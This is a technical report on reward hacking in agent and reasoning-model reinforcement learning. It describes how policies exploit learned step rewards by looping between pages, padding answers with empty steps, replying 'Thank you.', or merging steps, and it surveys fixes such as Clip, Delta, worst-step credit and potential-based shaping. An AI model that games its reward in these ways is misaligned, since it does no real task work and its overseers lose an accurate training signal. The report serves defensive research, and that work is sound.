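# Training choices that limit exploitation of learned process rewards in agent reinforcement learning

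## What is a learned step reward, and how does an agent exploit it?

A learned step reward is a number that a trained model assigns to one action of an AI agent, before anyone knows whether the agent will finish its task. Developers use these rewards in reinforcement learning to train agents that browse the web, operate apps or call software tools. The agent attempts tasks many times, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Step rewards help identify which actions were useful, but they also let an agent earn reward without finishing its task. Researchers have proposed many changes to training that are intended to prevent this.

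### The basic terms

The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of what the model observed and did in one complete attempt at a task. A *step* is a single action in that record, such as a click or a tool call, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it.

At the end of the rollout, a *verifier* decides whether the agent completed the task. The verifier may be a program that checks a shop's database for the order the agent was asked to place, or a second language model that reads the attempt. Its decision determines the *outcome reward*, which the agent receives once, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *process reward*, or step reward, is a reward the agent receives for a single step, before the outcome is known. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned model that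 produces process rewards.

The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes out this sum for outcome rewards and for step rewards. With an outcome reward alone, every term except the last is zero, so the return equals the verifier's decision. With step rewards, each step adds a term, so a longer rollout has more terms.

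Training algorithms rarely use a raw reward as it stands. They compare it with a baseline, and the difference is the *advantage*: how much better an action or a rollout did than the baseline. A common algorithm for language-model agents, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

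Suppose the agent attempts a task four times and only the first attempt succeeds, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the success gets +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. The algorithm raises the probability of everything the agent did in the first attempt and lowers the probability of what it did in the other three.

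*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation for its video-editing agents, which here means dividing by three. *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, divides by the size of the group instead, which would make the advantages about +1.73 and −0.58. With either method, if all members of a group earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero.

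### Why long tasks tempt trainers to pay for steps

Under GRPO with an outcome reward, every step of a rollout gets the same advantage. This is crude but workable for short tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds step rewards because a redundant click in a successful rollout otherwise gets as much credit as the click that mattered.

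Another problem is that all four attempts at a hard task may fail. All four advantages are then zero, and the algorithm learns nothing from four long, compute-intensive rollouts. This can happen repeatedly early in training.

Web tasks have visible milestones. An agent filling in an application has to find the form, complete the fields, reach the review page and submit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes the temptation to reward each of these steps. It explains that if filling a field earns a reward on its own, the model fills fields over and over and never submits. Trainers still reward steps. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), the reward for each action by a phone-operating agent is the outcome reward plus a weighted step reward.

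Zhao and colleagues trained a model on four kinds of film-trailer editing, with another language model scoring each turn. On the longest kind, which averaged more than 60 turns, the final score was 0.201 with the outcome reward alone and 0.239 with step rewards added at a constant weight. On the three shorter kinds, the constant step rewards made the results worse. The benefit therefore seems to depend a good deal on task length, and long tasks also give an agent the most opportunity to collect step rewards.

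### Where a PRM gets its labels

A PRM is trained on labeled steps, but for agents it is unclear what the labels should mean. In mathematics, a label can record whether a line of the solution is correct. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions have no such clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button and lose almost nothing. An agent that needs to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like moving away from the goal but is necessary. Labels for agents are therefore meant to capture progress or the chance of eventual success.

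People are the most direct source of marks for individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), human experts marked 8,509 steps from 1,000 rollouts of tool-using agents. A step got +1 if it clearly advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts marked each rollout independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Every annotator had a computer-science degree, at least a year's experience with language models, and a passing score on a qualifying test. These requirements help explain why human marks remain scarce.

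A second source of step labels is the policy's own success rate. The trainer has the policy finish the task several times from the point just after a step and measures how often it succeeds. In the variant that Xi and colleagues describe, the step gets a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. With eight continuations per step, labelling one 20-step rollout takes 160 further rollouts. *AgentRM* (2025) arranges the attempts as a search tree to avoid repeated exploration, and Xi and colleagues replace most of the continuations with estimates built from the PRM's own successive predictions. Neither method helps much on a live website. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can copy or reset a live page at will, or undo a form submission.

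The remaining option is a judge model, a general-purpose language model that a trainer prompts to rate each step. Judge models need no training or resets, but they are lenient. Fan and colleagues compared 20 models with the human marks. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, matched people on 81.6% of steps, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, matched them on 68.5%. A breakdown of these two models' errors showed that both gave +1 too freely, often to steps that people had marked as neutral. This leniency is a problem in a training signal because an agent can produce any number of harmless, pointless steps.

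### Web-Shepherd and its benchmark

*WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduces a PRM for web navigation. The researchers combined human and machine labelling, so *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes the method as semi-automated. Human annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites and recorded how they completed them. For each expert action, the researchers sampled alternatives from several language models, used rules to filter out equally good ones, and kept up to five of the rest as rejected actions. This gave 9,473 expert actions and 30,960 rejected ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task.

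The trained Web-Shepherd works in two stages. It first writes a checklist for the user's instruction. Then, given the current page and a proposed action, it writes some feedback and judges each item on the list as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score comes from the probabilities behind those words:

item score = P("Yes") + 0.5 × P("In Progress")

The step's score is the average over the items and over several samples of the feedback. Each item scores its "Yes" probability plus half its "In Progress" probability. For example, a restaurant booking might have three items. If the search for the right town has a "Yes" probability of 0.9 and an "In Progress" probability of 0.1, it scores 0.95. The cuisine filter, with 0.2 and 0.6, scores 0.5, and the reservation page, with 0 and 0.1, scores 0.05. The step then scores 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

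To test such models, Kim and colleagues also made WebRewardBench, a set of 776 steps from 220 tasks. Each step pairs one correct action with four incorrect ones, and the PRM has to give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. A stricter measure, trajectory accuracy, counts a task only if the PRM gets every step right.

| Scoring model, with a reference checklist | Test tasks | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
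|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | WebArena (69 steps) | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | Mind2Web (707 steps) | 80.4–85.9% | 51.3–61.2% |
| GPT-4o | WebArena (69 steps) | 53.6% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | Mind2Web (707 steps) | 46.5–52.0% | 5.1–11.6% |

The specialised model performs far better than the prompted one, though its most impressive result is based on very few steps. On the larger Mind2Web portion, Web-Shepherd makes at least one mistake in about 40 to 50% of tasks.

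Kim and colleagues used the scores for search. The agent proposed five candidate actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score, which raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini on a set of 165 web tasks from 23.64% to 34.55%. They left reinforcement learning to future work. Search only compares scores for candidate actions at the same step, whereas reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, adds up scores across steps. Web-Shepherd's score reflects how much of the checklist is complete, so an agent that has completed half of it can expect about half a point for each further step, even if nothing changes. This does no harm when the scores only rank candidates, but when they are summed, it rewards the agent for waiting. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, proves that under a reward of this type, a policy that gathers partial evidence, holds on to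 it and never answers collects more total reward than one that makes steady progress to completion, and that the gap grows linearly with the number of steps allowed.

### The kettle

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an agent has to buy a kettle from an online shop. A PRM gives 0.5 for reaching the search results page, 0.7 for reaching a product page and 0.9 for reaching the cart. A purchase that the verifier confirms earns 1 and ends the rollout. The trainer adds up all the rewards in the rollout.

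| Route | Steps | Total reward | Kettle bought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, product, cart, purchase | 4 | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.1 | Yes |
| Ten laps between results and product | 20 | 10 × (0.5 + 0.7) = 12 | No |
| Nine laps, then cart and purchase | 20 | 10.8 + 0.9 + 1 = 12.7 | Yes |

Each score is sensible on its own, because a product page is closer to a purchase than a list of results is. But three laps earn 3.6, which is already more than buying the kettle directly. The last row shows that the best use of twenty steps is to loop for as long as possible and buy at the end. This earns 12.7, while looping until the steps run out without buying earns 12, so the purchase adds little.

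The agent can learn this behavior without planning it. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, three go straight to the purchase and one happens to go back and forth ten times. The rewards are 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 12, with a mean of 5.325 and a standard deviation of 4.45. The three purchases each get an advantage of −0.5 and the looping rollout gets +1.5, the same advantages that the three failures and the one success got in the earlier group. The algorithm makes going back more likely and buying less likely, so the next group will probably contain more loops.

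This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which the training reward goes up while performance on the true objective stagnates or falls. The problem is much older than language models. In 1998, researchers gave a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle extra reward for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to the mathematical form of the added rewards.

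Current agents also exploit step rewards. In the video-editing experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the judge's step rewards at first encouraged the agent to use its tools better and look at the footage more. With the weight of the step rewards held constant, the agent then drifted into excessive reasoning and redundant tool calls. Its step rewards kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its outcome scores fell. In mathematical reasoning, *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a problem similar to the kettle loop, called "step inflation".

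### Three conditions

The loop in the kettle shop depends on a scoring error that the policy can reach. The PRM gives the tenth visit to the results page the same 0.5 as the first, although the tenth is worth nothing. Every learned scorer makes errors, but many are harmless because the agent never gets near them. The agent can reach this one by pressing the back button once. Kim and colleagues report a similar problem in Web-Shepherd, where one of the most frequent errors was failing to account properly for what earlier actions had already done, which led the agent to repeat itself. Adversarial testing and training the PRM on hard negatives, which are examples it mistakes for progress, both target errors that the policy can reach.

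The loop also requires a total reward that grows with the number of steps. If only the highest step score counted, ten laps would be worth 0.7, the same as one. Summing the scores lets a small error add up without limit. Removing the sum does not correct the scores themselves, however. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, each turn's score affected only that turn's advantage, after a comparison with the other rollouts at the same turn, and the redundant tool calls still appeared. Methods that aim to limit the growth in total reward include other rules for combining scores, penalties for repeated states, and outcome gating, which counts step rewards only if the verifier accepts the result.

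Finally, the looping rollouts have to be unlike the PRM's training data, since a PRM trained on many such loops with low scores would presumably have learned to score them low. Web-Shepherd learned from human expert trajectories and single wrong actions branching off them, so its data include no trajectories that circle between two pages ten times. Peng and colleagues deliberately generated wrong actions that repeat an earlier operation or return to an earlier page, but these made up only 252 of their 9,821 training pairs.

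This mismatch gets worse during training. Pan and colleagues explain that as the policy changes, it visits situations further and further from the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This is known as *distribution shift*. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score in situations the training data barely covers. Distribution shift is also a reason to read the WebRewardBench figures with some care, because the incorrect actions in that benchmark came from three ordinary language models that had not been trained against the PRM under test.

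To limit distribution shift, developers can retrain the PRM on the policy's latest rollouts, derive implicit step rewards from new outcome labels as they arrive, or optimise conservatively, for instance with a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's action probabilities from moving away from those of a reference policy. A more drastic choice is to train without a PRM, as DeepSeek did when it trained its R1 model on reasoning tasks.

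## Why did DeepSeek decline to train reasoning models on neural process rewards?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of its training that September. The work began with R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. R1-Zero earned its reward under two fixed rules with equal weight (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The accuracy rule compared its final answer with the known answer, or ran its code against test cases. The format rule checked that its reasoning was inside the required tags, but neither rule checked whether that reasoning was sound.

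R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps (policy updates). With 32 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each, it made about 5.3 million attempts. Training on this scale gives a policy many chances to encounter an error in a learned scorer.

### The stated reasons

The researchers write that they "abstain from applying neural reward models" to reasoning tasks, whether the models score outcomes or steps, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would be the natural fix, but they add that this takes substantial computing resources and complicates the training pipeline. They were a little more tentative in the January version, where they wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking"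 (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026).

None of this is specific to step rewards. The team's objections to PRMs in particular come in a short section on unsuccessful attempts, in the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It lists three limits:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
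- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it costs extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

A web agent's steps are easy to tell apart, but a trainer could reasonably divide a long chain of reasoning into steps at every sentence, every equation or every change of approach.

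The researchers explain more fully why steps are hard to judge elsewhere in the supplement, where they justify choosing GRPO over an older algorithm, PPO. PPO normally needs a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. They argue that this prediction becomes less feasible as reasoning gets longer, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. R1-Zero did this more as training progressed, and its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold. A PRM that marks down every wrong line would also penalise an attempt that tries a wrong idea, notices the error and recovers.

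The claim that hacking follows "inevitably" is the strongest of the three and the least supported. The DeepSeek team uses the weaker word "susceptible" in the main paper, and supports the stronger claim by citing a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues rather than with an experiment of its own. The team also writes that its failures do not imply that these approaches are incapable of producing effective reasoning models. It found PRMs good at reranking a set of finished answers and at assisting guided search, which is also how Kim and colleagues used Web-Shepherd. But the team concluded that in its own experiments these advantages were limited compared with the computational overhead that a PRM added to large-scale reinforcement learning. That conclusion could change with a PRM that is more reliable or needs less compute.

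### What the published evidence covers

The *Nature* supplement does contain a graph of reward hacking. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rises while the policy's success rate on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The Codeforces axis runs only from 0.28 to 0.36, so the drop is only several percentage points.

The reward in that graph came from a helpfulness reward model, not from a PRM. To build it, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, compare pairs of responses to the same request. They asked for four judgments per pair, put the two responses in random order each time, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers. This produced 66,000 pairs, none from reasoning questions. The finished model scored only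 the final summary that a user would read, not the reasoning before it.

The graph is therefore indirect evidence even about outcome rewards for reasoning. The reward model learned what a helpful summary looks like from non-reasoning requests and was never meant to measure programming skill. Some of the decline could come from the policy exploiting errors in the reward model, as the researchers suggest, and some from the policy giving up one skill for another. The graph has only two lines, which aren't enough to separate these causes. It also provides no evidence about faults specific to step rewards, such as the kettle loop.

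Despite this hacking, DeepSeek still used learned rewards to train R1. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 was trained in several stages, the last of which was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it had found that more training on them may lead to hacking. Over the whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. The higher rating shows that a short period of training on a learned reward was compatible with better reasoning scores, but not that the preference rewards were harmless, because this stage also used rule-based rewards for reasoning.

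No comparable record exists for PRMs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified technical details after *Nature*'s reviewers pressed for more information. The account of the failed PRM attempt still has no training curve, scores or description of the PRM. Readers cannot tell how large the PRM was, where its labels came from or how the trainers combined its scores, so they cannot judge which remedy might have helped.

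Later papers have sometimes treated DeepSeek's statement as an experimental result. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the R1 report as demonstrating that PRMs brought no significant gains in complex reasoning. DeepSeek reported that conclusion without publishing the measurements. Other groups provide better evidence of hacked PRMs in mathematics, and the next section describes their experiments.

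### Other developers, and DeepSeek after R1

Feng and colleagues name Kimi 1.5, QwQ-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero as other models that, like DeepSeek's, reached strong results on complex reasoning without process-level supervision. These examples show that leaving out process rewards was common among developers in early 2025, but not that they shared a reason for it. A developer might skip process reward models because they are vulnerable to reward hacking, because labels are expensive, or because rewards for final answers were working well enough.

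More recent models use learned judges for other purposes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document these practices only partly. GLM-5's criteria cover qualities such as expressiveness and coherence in chat and role-play.

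DeepSeek already preferred rule-based rewards before R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the team explained that it used rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and kept a learned reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. It applied the same policy to agents in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), using a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language on both reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates each response against a rubric written for that prompt.

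*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. It still uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. The paper describes the resulting scores as highly robust. This removes the separate, frozen reward model, which can become inaccurate as the policy changes, but the policy might fail to notice its own mistakes. The judge scores whole trajectories, so its scores are not process rewards.

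Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) departed most sharply from the R1 position in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they used a learned verifier as the reward model to train a model to write proofs. They had little choice, because many proof problems have no final answer for a rule to check. They also objected to final-answer rewards more generally, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors.

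Their verifier reads a finished proof, lists its problems and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The researchers first trained it to match the scores of human experts, and saw that this training had a loophole of its own. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0. A verifier that also gives 0 earns full reward, even if the flaw it describes does not exist. They closed the loophole with a second model that checks whether the reported problems are real, and multiplied the results:

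verifier reward = format × score accuracy × quality of the reported problems

An invented flaw now reduces the last factor, and therefore the whole reward, to 0. The second model's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

The team also did the retraining that it had cited as a reason against neural rewards for R1. In each round, the researchers improved the verifier, then trained the proof writer against it. The new proofs provided harder cases for the next verifier. By the last two rounds, labelling was fully automatic. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and a low score counted only if enough of the analyses behind it passed a check.

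Human experts then graded the system's highest-scoring proofs. The system earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results relied on a large search at test time, but they are good evidence that the verifier's scores still reflected the proofs' actual quality after the policy had trained on them. DeepSeek later used the same reward method for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental reasoning variant of V3.2.

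So hacking evidently did not make a neural reward useless for reasoning. Unlike a PRM, however, the verifier gives one score to a complete proof, and a proof writer cannot raise that score simply by adding steps.

### Do models learn to judge steps without a PRM?

Another argument against PRMs is that reinforcement learning on final answers may already teach a model to recognise bad steps. Feng and colleagues tested this with ProcessBench, a set of worked mathematics solutions, some of which contain errors. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

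| Model | Kind of model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained as a PRM | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained as a PRM | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General chat model | 49.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained as a PRM | 31.5 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the top two results to pure reinforcement learning. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because R1 also had supervised training on reasoning examples, and a reasoning model can think at length before giving a verdict. Their own training run is a cleaner test. They rewarded a base model with 7 billion parameters only for solving mathematics problems, and measured both its accuracy on problems and its ability to judge solution steps during training. Both improved together, and on the easier problem sets the ability to judge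 steps rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, ahead of accuracy. Part of that early gain might come from the base model learning to follow the judging instructions.

They also checked whether a PRM helps a strong model choose among its own attempts. QwQ-32B made 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. Taking the most common answer gave 86.7%, and so did choosing with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Having QwQ-32B score its own attempts gave 90.0%, one more problem out of 30. DeepSeek's remark that PRMs are good at reranking may therefore apply mainly to weaker policies.

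The ability to judge solutions is least reliable on problems the model cannot solve, where a trainer would need it most. According to counts reported by Feng and colleagues, R1 correctly judged 82% of the given solutions to ProcessBench problems it could solve, but only 69% for problems it could not. On hard competition problems, models also tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On one problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 attempts as correct, but only two of them were. R1 accepted 39 of its own attempts at the same problem, of which ten were correct.

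This leniency makes the study easier to reconcile with Shao and colleagues, who write that training on final answers does not naturally teach models to verify proofs, and that models trained this way often accept obviously flawed ones. Reinforcement learning seems to teach models a fair amount about spotting errors in problems they can solve, but much less about spotting them in harder problems. Feng and colleagues used the self-judgments only to choose among finished solutions, so no policy in their study could learn which mistakes the judge misses.

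## How should step scores be combined so that extra steps do not pay?

The simplest way to use a PRM in reinforcement learning is to add up its scores, add the outcome reward, and train the policy to maximise the total. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, did this with mathematics problems, three months before DeepSeek released R1. They published the details that DeepSeek's account lacks, including how they built the PRM, what the hacked answers looked like and how far accuracy fell. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues whose 2022 paper DeepSeek cited.)

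### Paying for empty steps

The researchers used PPO to train the policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their PRM started from the same model. They labeled each step in its training data by the success of eight continuations from a larger model. The PRM scored each step between 0 and 1, and a correct final answer earned 5, so six steps scored near 1 were worth more than the answer.

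The policy learned to write many short steps. In one sample, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The response opens with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Both steps name an activity without carrying it out. Much later steps consist of "ready" and "nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. No step can earn more than 1, so the response's total return of 146.42 required more than 140 steps.

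The PRM gave the late steps low scores, but those scores were still positive, so summing them meant that each extra step increased the total reward.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the greedy column the model always chose its most probable next token, and in the sampling column it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
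|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answers + summed PRM scores (after epoch 1) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answers + PRM scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Rewarding the model with the sum of its step scores cut its greedy accuracy by more than half after one pass through the training questions.

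### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which appear in the last three rows of the table. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

step reward = min(PRM score − threshold, 0)

The maximum reward for a step is now zero, so adding steps cannot raise the total, and adding poor ones lowers it. In the researchers' test, each nonsense step appended to a correct solution reduced its return further. The drawback is that the PRM's reward no longer distinguishes an adequate step from an excellent one, and the trainer has to pick a threshold that most reasonable steps will pass.

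*Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

step reward = PRM score of this step − PRM score of the next step

The last two steps of the response are exceptions. The last step gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. The second-to-last step keeps its full score. For the direct route in the kettle shop, where the pages score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 before the purchase, the step rewards are −0.2, −0.2, 0.9 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the score of the first step. The scores cancel in the same way from any later starting point, so the return from a step is its own score plus the outcome reward, however many steps follow.

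Moving from the results to a product page earns −0.2, which seems wrong because the move is progress. It works because PPO credits a step with the return from that point on, not with its single reward. Crediting each step only with its own reward, as Zhao and colleagues did with their turn scores in video editing, would penalize progress here.

Simpler corrections did worse. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the scores by the number of steps and, separately, subtracting a penalty that grew by a fixed amount with each step. When they padded correct solutions by hand, both corrections gave the padded solution a higher return than the original once they had repeated the last sentence enough times.

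The researchers then trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using Clip and Delta together. Compared with training on correct answers alone, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points, and sampling accuracy rose by between 0.41 and 1.84 points. The choice of combining rule made a difference of about 20 points for the smallest model, while a PRM with a good rule added less than 2 points. That gain may not justify building a PRM, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

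### Valuing a rollout by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who use PRMs to choose among finished answers usually rate each answer by its lowest step score, while people who used PRMs in training were adding the scores up. Its method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. The return from any step up to and including the lowest-scoring one is that lowest score, and the return from any later step is zero.

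To get this result without rewriting the training algorithm, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

weight = exp(−score / T) / (sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps)

T is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. A smaller T puts more weight on the worst step. On the direct kettle route, weighting turns the scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 into about 0.43, 0.08 and 0.01, which sum to 0.53. Ten laps between the results and a product page total 0.52. The weights always add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the scores and cannot exceed the highest score.

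Cheng and colleagues compare the two rules on one answer, which had three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summed credit gave the first planning step a large advantage of 2.54 and every solution step a negative advantage. A policy trained this way learns to plan and never calculate, as happened in the runs that used summed credit. Worst-step credit made all nine advantages slightly negative, with the lowest at the first wrong step.

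The main experiments used a PRM trained on human labels and about 8,000 problems. They compared training on the PRM alone, on verified answers alone, and on a mixture in which the PRM scored everything and only a tenth of the problems had known answers. With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when the verified answers were included. By training step 80, the average benchmark score was around 30, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. Runs that used the worst step's score instead stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. They needed only about 30% as many training steps as verified answers alone to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

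| Average over five mathematics benchmarks | Untrained | PRM only | Verified answers only | PRM + 10% verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The headline average of 53.3 depends heavily on one benchmark. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the mixture scored 82.5 and verified answers alone scored 60.0. Without AMC23, the averages are nearly equal, at 45.95 and 45.33. The advantage on the other two models is spread more evenly across benchmarks and is about 3.5 points without AMC23. All of these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not reflect anything that went wrong later.

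### The hacks that remained

In the PRM-only run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. The PRM scores steps from left to right, without information about whether more steps follow. "Thank you." contains no mistake, so it scores well, and because it is the only step, the minimum step score is also high. The same failure occurred in every PRM-only experiment with PURE. Adding the known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

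The policy also learned to hack the reward by writing its whole response as one very long step. The PRM divided responses at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them. Cheng and colleagues traced this to their advantage baseline, which subtracted the group's average step reward once for every step. Of two responses with the same total reward, the one with more steps therefore lost more. They replaced it with a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps.

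Checking responses against known answers did not remove the danger entirely. After the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, training was stable until step 361, when the policy produced some long, repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving these responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition check missed.

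The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites PURE's results to support the claim that summed credit is a primary cause of PRM hacking. That seems right for the early collapse, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues also support it. But changing the summation rule only delayed the hacking from step 25 to step 270, so summation cannot be the only cause.

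Worst-step credit also penalises mistakes that are later corrected, which may matter more for agents than for mathematics. An agent can often undo a wrong click easily, yet the whole rollout still gets that click's score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Step-GRPO* that the minimum can overemphasise detours in this way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several rules for combining step scores into one reward. The maximum brought very little improvement, probably because the policy could rely on one overrated step. Responses kept getting longer under the minimum, the mean and the maximum. A weighted average that favoured early and high-scoring steps gave shorter responses and better accuracy. However, this rule also divides the reward by the logarithm of the number of steps (plus a constant), so some of the shortening may come from that division rather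 than the weights.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

A much older answer comes with a proof. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the looping cyclist mentioned earlier with *shaping*, which means giving a learner extra rewards to guide it toward a goal. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts, the cyclist could collect unlimited reward by riding in small circles, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the half that took it further away.

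Ng and colleagues worked out in 1999 what form the extra reward must take to avoid this. The trainer assigns each state a number called its *potential*, written Φ, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for a step is the change in potential:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models sets it to 1, meaning no discount. In that case, the bonuses over a rollout that passes through states 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N add up like this:

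[Φ(1) − Φ(0)] + [Φ(2) − Φ(1)] + … + [Φ(N) − Φ(N−1)] = Φ(N) − Φ(0)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the agent returns to the state where it started, these two cancel and the loop adds no reward. The cyclist therefore loses exactly as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the version for any discount factor:

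return with bonuses = original return + γ^N × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

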